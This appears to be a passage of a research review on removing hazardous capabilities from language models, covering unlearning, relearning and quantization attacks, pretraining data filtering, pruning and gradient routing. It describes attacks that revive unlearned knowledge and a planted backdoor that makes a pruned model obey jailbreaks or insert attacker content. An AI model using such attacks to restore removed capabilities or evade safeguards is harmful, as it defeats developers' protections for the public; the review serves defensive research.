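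The result was different for a fourth set of facts, random birth years for invented people, which the model learned by fine-tuning before unlearning. Retraining was effective at recovering these facts after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from a short round of fine-tuning are learned more shallowly and are easier to remove, so experiments that use such facts, as TOFU does, may overstate how well unlearning works. Retraining on T may instead have been the wrong attack, since Xiang and colleagues did recover TOFU facts by steering.

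The birthdays also allowed a test on a model that had never seen any of them, which real history doesn't allow. Retraining that model on T raised its score to 31.2% at most, so T leaked very little about V.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a capability is gone if the same test has already detected a capability known to be present. Deeb and Roger created such a known case by training a model on the birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen, until it got 98% right. They then froze the lower half and applied unlearning only to the upper half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but the lower layers still held what they had learned. Retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

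*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Hofstätter and colleagues use models of this kind to measure how much of a hidden capability each elicitation method can recover, which is possible because the tester already knows what the model can do.

The retraining test requires facts that are independent of one another, which seriously limits its use for the capabilities that worry security researchers most. Nobody can divide the ability to write code, for example, into two halves that don't help with each other. Even for facts, the test could fail if each one were hidden in a different place in the model, because retraining on those in T would then not help recover those in V.

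### How little training elicits a skill

For skills, the amount of training needed may be a better clue. Earlier tests counted the steps a model took to regain its score, but as Deeb and Roger note, nobody knew what count would show that the knowledge had gone. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training examples. They call it excess description length, or EDL:

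EDL = sum over training examples of (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. The result is in bits if the losses use base-2 logarithms.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both have a loss of 0.5 bits after 1,000 questions. If the first model reaches 0.5 after only five examples, its EDL is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000, its excess loss averages 0.75 bits per question and its EDL is 750 bits. The first model probably had the skill already and only needed to learn what the task was.

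Real models often behave like the first one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports fine-tuning experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Bits That Count*, a later study using EDL, found that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit it. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

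However, a quick early gain may only mean that the model has learned the format, such as replying with a letter, rather than revealed a hidden skill. Donoway and colleagues treat this as a separate early effect. Slow learning can also mislead if the developer has deliberately made the model hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tried their test on RepNoise, which does this by adding noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. With a narrower search, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

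### Recovery through rounding and harmless training

Sometimes a model regains its knowledge when nobody is attacking it. Many users quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The simplest method rounds every weight w in a group to a multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ)

With 4 bits, the rounding step Δ may be about a seventh of the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 0.7, Δ is 0.1, and weights of 0.302 and 0.298 both round to 0.3. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.302 to 0.298, rounding erases that change. Knight Capital's engineers similarly revived Power Peg by changing something other than Power Peg itself.

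Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can restore most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The researchers attribute this to the very small learning rates that developers use to protect a model's other abilities, which leave its weights close to where they started.

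Later results on the news articles show the same effect, but its size varies. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) reports that retained knowledge rises from about 13% to 54% on average. Its method, which simulates rounding the most sensitive weights during unlearning, only partly helps. For one version of gradient ascent, the score for forgotten knowledge was 27.1 at full precision, 50.9 after rounding, and 33.0 after rounding with the method.

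*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, because it needs no special prompts or further training. With the paper's new method, quantization still raised the knowledge score on the news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, though it lowered the score on the books. *KUDA* (2026) presents another unlearning method and reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits.

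Hazardous knowledge seems to come back less readily. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used gradient ascent to lower Llama-3.1 8B's WMDP biosecurity score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and quantization raised it only to 31.0%. When they used NPO instead, quantization lowered the score by two points. The largest rise in their main results was 13 points, in Qwen3 8B's cybersecurity score after a variant of NPO.

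Sadhu and colleagues calculate that typical unlearning changes each weight by 47 to 828 times less than the rounding step, and conclude that rounding erases these changes. But rounding can't erase the whole effect of unlearning, or Llama's score would have returned to about 76%. If a weight lies near a rounding boundary, a tiny change can push it across, and then it moves a full step. When the changes are a hundredth of a step, about one weight in a hundred crosses, so a good part of the combined effect can survive. Gradient ascent had also cut this model's MMLU score from 60% to 24%, and a model that damaged may have had little usable knowledge left to recover. Sadhu and colleagues' own method enforces a minimum size for the changes it makes, and the biosecurity score of the model unlearned this way fell from 43% to 39% after quantization.

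Harmless fine-tuning is another routine operation that can weaken unlearning. Che and colleagues included training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, among their tampering attacks. Across the 65 models, its pattern of success was closer to that of simpler prompt attacks than to that of training on biology papers. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on ordinary company documents could therefore accidentally revive some of the unlearned knowledge.

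Quantizing a model rounds its weights and adds no facts about Harry Potter, so if the model can recall those facts again afterwards, that is unusually clear evidence that the knowledge was still there. If it can't, the tester has ruled out only one weak attack.

### Activation fragmentation

Peleg and colleagues look for signs of knowledge without attacking the model. Like Seyitoğlu and colleagues, they take the model's activations on a question and subtract its activations on an anonymised version. The resulting vectors should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. Peleg and colleagues call this scattering activation fragmentation.

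For one of their nine measures, they sort the questions into ten batches, average the difference vectors in each batch and scale each average to length one. The measure is the mean squared distance between pairs of these averages. The squared distance between two unit vectors with cosine c is 2 − 2c, so a nearly parallel pair with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.2 and a perpendicular pair scores 2.

In ten models from three families, all nine measures separated 96 questions about Harry Potter from 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors. The gap on the distance measure averaged 1.2. However, some of the scatter may come from mixing subjects. The Harry Potter questions share one subject, but TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so its 100 questions must cover at least five authors.

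Whether the measure can tell how recoverable knowledge is after unlearning is harder to establish. For this, Peleg and colleagues used the unlearned models from their steering experiments, which came from five methods: gradient ascent, DPO, RMU, and NPO with and without an extra penalty. They compared steering with three other attacks:

| Attack | How it works | Correlation between scatter and recovery |
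|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | puts worked examples in the prompt | −0.51 |
| Optimised suffix | appends a string found by using the model's gradients | +0.45 |
| Activation steering | adds a vector to the activations | +0.48 |
| Membership inference | guesses from the outputs whether a text was in the training data | none reliable |

The three correlations use different measures of scatter, each chosen from those that predicted the attack in question. More scatter is associated with less recovery through examples in the prompt but more through suffixes and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples work only if the model has one coherent direction to follow, while the other two attacks work better when there are many directions to exploit. They haven't tested this explanation.

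A developer therefore can't treat high scatter as a sign of safety without knowing which attack to expect. The negative correlation is also of limited practical use, because examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing after any of the methods, so the differences between methods were very small.

### Restoring what a retrained model never learned

Successful attacks can also mislead, as a study of image classifiers shows. In *Suppression or Deletion* (February 2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on a large image collection to sort pictures into ten classes. They then used 12 methods to make it forget one class, such as birds.

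To attack the result, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, and picked out the features specific to the forgotten class. For each picture, they replaced the value of each such feature in the unlearned model with

new value = u + α(o − u)

where u is the value in the unlearned model, o is the value in the original model on the same picture, and α is 10. If a feature has the value 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original, the new value is 10, ten times what the original model had.

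After this treatment, the models produced by most of the methods recognised birds again. So did the retrained model used for comparison, which Jang and colleagues made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on only the other nine classes. The retrained model never labelled a bird correctly on its own, but with the restored features it got between 95.7% and 99.6% right, depending on the layer. On a second set of pictures, with petrol pumps as the missing class, the figures ranged from 43% to 99%.

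Jang and colleagues conclude that the model kept general features of birds from its pretraining, which retraining on nine classes did not remove. That is plausible, and it would matter to anyone who wanted the model to have no concept of a bird. But keeping those features doesn't show that the model stored anything from the bird pictures it was supposed to forget, because the retrained model was not trained on them. The attack may also have supplied the answer, because it copied and amplified features from a model that could recognise the bird in that same picture.

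One method, EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues regard this as effective deletion, but the reset layers may instead have lost the ability to use the features the attack supplied.

### A baseline and an attack budget

A fair test applies the same attack to the unlearned model and to a second model that never had the capability. Suppose the attack is 16 steps of training, after which the unlearned model scores 66% on virology. If the comparison model scores 30% after the same training, most of the recovered knowledge was already in the unlearned model's weights. If it scores 60%, the unlearned model mainly learned the subject during the attack, and the unlearning may have worked quite well.

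Few benchmarks include a model retrained without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU and MUSE do, though many researchers who use TOFU leave the comparison out. WMDP does not include one. A low score on its own can also mislead because it may be too low. A model retrained without some data may still give partly correct answers, while one that refuses everything scores zero.

A developer building a comparison model for virology would have to keep the subject out of the data from the start of training. Peleg and colleagues consider this too expensive for their purposes and say there is no true standard for a model's knowledge. Models trained on filtered data come closest to one.

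Testers also have to state how much data and computing time the attacker could use. With enough textbooks and computing time, anyone can teach virology to a model that has never encountered it, so no model can resist every attack. The test should therefore check whether recovering the capability takes about as much data and computing time as teaching it to the comparison model.

The attack budget should include the attacker's access, the training data, the number of examples and steps, and the number of settings tried. Deeb and Roger, for example, tried six learning rates and counted the best result. The budget should also include whether the attacker has the original model. Jang and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both assumed that the attacker does, which is reasonable when the original is public but not when the developer has released only the unlearned version. For open-weight models,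 the budget should be large, because the developer can't recall the weights if someone later tries a stronger attack.

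## Removing capabilities by unlearning, data filtering and pruning

Filtering a subject out of the training data comes closest to deleting a function from a program, but it requires training a new model, so developers would rather remove the knowledge from one that is already trained. Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better than RMU does.

### Editing the embeddings

Most erasure methods change the middle layers of a model. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that this overlooks the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. If the vector for "Hogwarts" keeps its associations with Harry Potter, the model can relearn the erased facts more easily.

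Their method, EMBER, breaks each token's embedding e into features that it shares with other tokens:

e = sum of yᵢzᵢ + error

Here zᵢ is a direction shared by a small group of tokens, and yᵢ measures how much of it this token has. EMBER finds the features that belong mainly to tokens from texts about the unwanted subject, asks another language model to check the choice, and subtracts them:

e′ = e − δ · (sum of yᵢzᵢ over the unwanted features)

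Setting δ to 1 removes exactly the measured contribution, but larger values often erase better. The token "Harry" can therefore lose its link to Hogwarts while keeping the one to the British prince.

The team tested EMBER on 18 subjects, including the Second World War and cannabis. Before erasure, Llama-3.1 8B correctly answered 84% of four-option questions about them, where guessing would give 25%. RMU lowered this to 23%, but fine-tuning on a few related paragraphs brought it back to 70%. With EMBER added to RMU, the same fine-tuning brought it back to only 47%. Combining EMBER with a companion method that removes similar features from the layers gave the best result, with a score of 29% after erasure and 35% after relearning.

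Making the model more resistant also weakened its other abilities. With the best combination, accuracy fell from 92% to 76% on neighbouring subjects and from 65% to 60% on MMLU. After unlearning Valentine's Day, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. EMBER edited only English tokens, so the subject may still be accessible in other languages.

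### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on versions of it without documents related to biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage is a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that distinguishes hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running it used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

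The strong filter used only the word list and discarded every document it caught, which was 8.4% of the text in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase the classifier kept some of the documents that the word list had caught, so the filter removed only 5% of the text. Both filters tended to discard too much, as an aggressive specification does in debloating.

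A test-taker who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other is a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options side by side.

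On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than one with circuit breakers, so by that measure filtering removed less than circuit breakers did. The team found no loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or the parts of MMLU outside biology. The models were fairly weak, though, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that discarding so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

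### Attacks on the filtered models

The main evidence for filtering is that filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. The team fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left their biology scores unchanged, but quickly defeated circuit breakers. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model on company documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

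O'Brien and colleagues also tested an attack on the activations. They searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the test. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not work on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models tricks for choosing among options, which seems likely because hidden knowledge of biology should have helped with both kinds of question.

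The filtered models did well when the facts were in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. An image viewer without a decoder can't open a file just because it is given the format's specification, but a language model can do something close to this by using information in its prompt that was missing from its training data.

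Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, because circuit breakers scramble the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. The combination also resisted attacks through prompts and activations better than filtering alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to misinform the model, not just withhold knowledge from it. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed these versions into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. They think that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the field to exploit weaknesses in the test.

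### Absent knowledge and fast relearning

It seems natural to explain the resistance by the absence of the knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that absence alone guarantees very little. In their simplest example, the input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs

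aX

with a single weight a. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. Its loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1. The model then answers everything correctly. It contained no information about the answer, but the rest of the model was ready to use it.

They also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rescaling a transformer's weights can speed up or slow down fine-tuning without changing any of the model's outputs. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on WMDP questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly and the filtered model 58.5%. A rescaled copy of the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model, even though it had been pretrained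 on the hazardous documents.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. Correct answers to training questions can partly reflect memorisation. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, a gap that could be chance with only three runs of each. In addition, only the filtered model in the main comparison was rescaled to speed up fine-tuning. The result does show that the number of fine-tuning steps needed depends partly on how the developer scaled the weights, which has nothing to do with what the model knows.

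### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a news report about a drought may contain one sentence on disease, and a medical article may contain pages of ordinary statistics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

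To label the tokens, they ran a sparse autoencoder on a larger model's activations and selected about 600 features related to medicine. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, then marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running the larger model over the whole training set would take too much compute, so they used the marked tokens to train a small classifier to label it instead.

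Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the original token.

They measured the effect by how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For the largest model trained with token removal, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute actually used. For document filtering, it was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in subjects further from medicine.

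The 7,000-fold figure measures wasted training, not the effort an attack requires. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, and document filtering required 1.5 times as many.

Token filtering also made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions, which is surprising because a model might need to understand a subject to know when to decline. After this training, the models with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That ability would be enough to refuse all medical questions, but not to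 separate safe ones from dangerous ones.

Both kinds of filtering depend on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels and found that even a few made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling as the critical difficulty and instead studies training that gathers unwanted knowledge into parameters that a developer can delete.

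### Suppression during pretraining

After filtering, a model can still learn about medicine from the text that remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the removed documents to reduce what the model learns about medicine while it learns everything else. They remove the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed documents.

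Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here it did limited damage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this is because ordinary training between the suppression steps keeps supporting useful predictions. Training software uses running averages of recent changes to guide the next one, and DETER keeps separate averages for learning and suppression. When the two shared their averages, suppression looked much stronger at the end of training, but almost all the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

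The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. The middle columns give the amount of fine-tuning on medical papers that each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The last column shows the damage to biology capabilities, measured as the increase in loss on biology questions before that fine-tuning.

| Method | Tokens needed (millions) | Relative to document filtering | Damage to biology |
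|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 | 20.4 | 0.59 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from three times as many tokens at 113 million weights to 20 times as many at a billion. At the largest size, it also damaged biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did.

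The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly the length of 20 novels, and about 0.01% of the model's training data. DETER's lead over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting, and none had more than about a billion weights.

The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering are not directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can probably get much of the way there by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer factual questions. Neither number is a general estimate of how many tokens it takes to undo a filter.

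### Pruning

Pruning resembles debloating more than filtering does, because it removes parts of a finished model. An engineer sets some weights to zero so that the model needs less memory. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, while others estimate how much each weight affects the output.

These methods are designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, not to remove a capability. Removing a capability by pruning requires knowing which weights it depends on, and in an ordinary model those weights also serve other purposes.

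Pruning can also add behaviour not seen before. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) show in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that an attacker can publish a model that looks harmless until the person who downloads it prunes it. They tested five models with the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. After pruning, the models complied with up to 95.7% of jailbreak attempts. In other versions of the attack, the pruned models refused up to 98.7% of harmless instructions or inserted content the attacker chose in up to 99.5% of cases.

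Debloating can also introduce new gadgets, but only by accident. In the pruning attack, the publisher plants the behaviour deliberately and an unsuspecting user activates it. The Knight Capital episode resembles the attack more closely in one respect, because staff there worsened the losses by removing software that had kept an old function inactive.

Anyone who prunes a model therefore has to repeat the safety tests. This is difficult for open-weight models, because the person pruning them is usually not the developer who can afford thorough testing.

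### Inferring what is missing

Unlike a program with a deleted function, a language model can sometimes reconstruct a missing fact from others that it still has.

A language model can infer a fact during training even if no training document states it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer further questions. Checking each document separately would give no reason to filter out any of those distances.

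Related facts that a model retains can also reveal a fact it has unlearned. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of Brookfield Place in Toronto, designed by the architects B+H. After unlearning, the model was much less certain that B+H had designed the building. But it still linked B+H to Brookfield Office Properties, and linked that company to the building as its owner. From these two links, another language model could infer the architect.

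*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a stricter definition of forgetting. Let K be the facts a model holds, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules for deriving one fact from others. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains after unlearning and Ω is everything the rules can derive from it.

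Meeting this definition also means removing some true and harmless facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, siblings in the Harry Potter books. A model that has unlearned that they are siblings can still infer it from the fact that they have the same parents. The paper's method searches for such chains of facts, then looks for a set of facts whose removal would break every chain. Among the possible sets, it looks for the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence.

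Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.8 that he is Ginny's, 0.95 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. Breaking both chains requires removing one fact about each parent. The pair with the lowest total confidence, 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, is the two facts about Ginny. Removing them erases who her parents are, although nobody had asked for that information to be removed. The total for all four facts would be 3.35. In the team's experiments, removing every supporting fact severely damaged the models, and removing the smaller set reduced the damage.

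The method can break only the chains it finds. Hazardous skills are also harder to map than family trees because they depend on judgement and procedure as well as separate facts.

Evidence suggests that reconstruction is limited, at least in small filtered models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on plenty of general science but scored no better than chance on the cloze test. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found something similar in models that predict protein sequences instead of words. When they left out the proteins of certain virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families and did not readily make up for the loss by learning from the remaining proteins.

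The largest of these filtered models had 6.9 billion weights, and none could reason nearly as well as current commercial systems. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

### Hazardous and useful knowledge overlap

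Even if a model can't reconstruct a deleted concept by itself, a user can supply it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that defines a tiger as a big striped cat and a zebra as a big striped animal that gallops. If a developer perfectly deletes the concept of a tiger to stop the model from reasoning about tigers, a user can still ask about a "big striped cat", and the model can reason about tigers again. Deleting "striped" too would prevent this, but the model would also lose the concept of a zebra.

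Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can solve this problem, because even a model that never read about tigers would have the same problem. They argue that developers still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports them, since models that had never seen the hazardous papers could use an abstract when given one.

Much of what a biologist needs to know to design a vaccine is also useful to someone who intends harm, and the two uses may differ only in purpose. This is why every method in the DETER comparison did some damage to biology capabilities. Overlap in software is usually easier to handle, because when two features share a library, an engineer can keep the library and delete the code that only one of them uses.

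A developer can avoid some of the conflict by making two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users, though the developer still has to decide whom to trust. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could produce the complete version by further training instead of starting again.

Filtering seems best suited to specific knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that it has worked poorly against toxic language. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to answer a virology question but not to be offensive. Skill at attacking networks probably falls between the two. Particular exploits are specific knowledge, but the models that broke into Zero Energy also relied on general problem-solving, and filtering that out would make a model bad at programming.

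### Raising the attacker's cost

None of these methods makes a capability impossible to restore, but security measures rarely make an attack impossible. Glarou and Jaggi describe their aim as making the unwanted material harder to learn while keeping the model useful.

How much data filtering hinders attackers depends on what they lack. The computing needed to undo it is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, and they restored the abilities of their own filtered protein models for under $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become substantial for much larger models.

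Obtaining the data may be a greater obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, even though it deliberately avoids the most dangerous information. An attacker would need similar material on the most dangerous topics and the expertise to recognise it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good such a dataset would have to be. This is hardly an obstacle for protein models, because most relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest restricting access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models.

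Anyone who restores the missing knowledge in an open-weight model can publish the result for others to download. Raising the cost of restoration from $5 to $100 would therefore achieve little, but requiring a rare dataset and a specialist might keep a restored model from appearing for years.

The argument is stronger for hosted models, whose users normally can't change the weights. If the training data contained no hazardous virology, a jailbreak that gets past the refusals reveals little hazardous knowledge. The attacker has to put the missing facts in the prompt, and the model has to reason about them at length. Rathi and Radford note that this gives an outside classifier much more text in which to detect the attempt.

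## Isolating capabilities in parts that can be deleted

A developer who filters virology out of the training data can't then offer a vaccine laboratory a model that knows virology without training the model further or training a second one. With isolation, the developer could instead train one model on everything, confine its knowledge of virology to a separate part of the model, and leave that part out of copies for users who don't need it.

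### Compartments in software

Software engineers call this practice compartmentalization. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy that divides a program into parts with separate privileges, and a mechanism that enforces the policy while the program runs. Each part, or compartment, can read, change or run only what the policy allows. If a browser keeps its image decoder in a compartment, an attacker who takes over the decoder with a malformed picture still can't read passwords from the rest of the browser's memory. A compartment can also protect a trusted part, such as the code that holds encryption keys, from the rest of the program.

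The processor and the operating system usually enforce limits on memory access. The operating system keeps a table of the memory each process may use, and the processor checks every access against it. Some programs, including V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, rely on software checks instead.

Compartments still have to exchange data, and an untrusted one can send data that causes a trusted one to misuse its privileges. Engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For example, if the decoder reports a false width for a picture and the browser uses it without checking, the browser may overwrite memory that the decoder could not access itself. Researchers have found flaws at the boundaries between compartments in Firefox, Chrome, the web server Nginx and the remote-login program OpenSSH. Compartments do help, though. In OpenSSH, they have limited the damage from flaws that would otherwise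 have let attackers run their own code.

Little production software uses compartments. Lefeuvre and colleagues looked at 1,520 widely installed programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found fewer than 56 with compartments. Most of the compartmentalized programs they studied have only two or three, and developers drew nearly all the boundaries by hand. Automatic tools can draw boundaries by following how data moves through a program, but these boundaries provide weaker protection when confidential data also flows through untrusted code. Microsoft put the graphics code of Windows NT in a separate compartment in the 1990s but soon reversed the decision because it slowed the system down.

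### Gradient routing

A language model doesn't come with a separate part for each subject, so researchers have tried to create such parts during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights each piece of training text can change.

In ordinary training, after the model has processed some text, a backward calculation finds the gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Every weight w moves a small step against its gradient g. In its simplest form, routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the text:

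w ← w − η · m · g

Here η is the step size. If m is 1, the text updates the weight normally. If m is 0, the text can't change the weight, but the model still uses the weight to process the text.

To remove a capability from a transformer, Cloud and colleagues add extra artificial neurons to some of its layers before training. On selected tokens from text that teaches the capability, they reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so the extra neurons do most of the learning. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage.

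The researchers first tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. When all these stories were labelled, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to retraining on 64 of them. After adjusting for the general damage gradient routing had done, the researchers found that it only matched RMU. But when some of the labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

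Missing labels do less harm here than in filtering, even though unlabelled forest stories train the whole model in both cases. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn features of forest stories from the labelled examples, and those features also help predict the unlabelled stories. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so they are less likely to learn the same features.

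An experiment with a model of 303 million weights supports this explanation. Whenever the next word was "California", the researchers let the gradient pass through only one number in the residual stream across 13 of the 20 layers. After training, that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted the gradient for those words. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

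The largest test used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and even more, by 1.94, on ordinary web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two biology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology papers, compared with 0.03 on web text.

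Some of the biology knowledge had evidently gathered in the chosen neurons. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than those words. Still, a short repair and two documents reversed about 90% of the increase in biology loss, which is a weak result for a method meant to prevent relearning.

### Selective GradienT Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* presents a stricter version from December 2025, called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). It sets aside one of the 32 attention heads in every layer, along with 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons. Training then depends on the label:

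| Training text | What processes it | Which weights it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | the whole model | only the set-aside part |
| Labelled as other text | the model without the set-aside part | only the rest |
| Unlabelled | the whole model | all of them |

The rule for other text trains the rest of the model to work without the set-aside weights. After training, the developer sets them all to zero.

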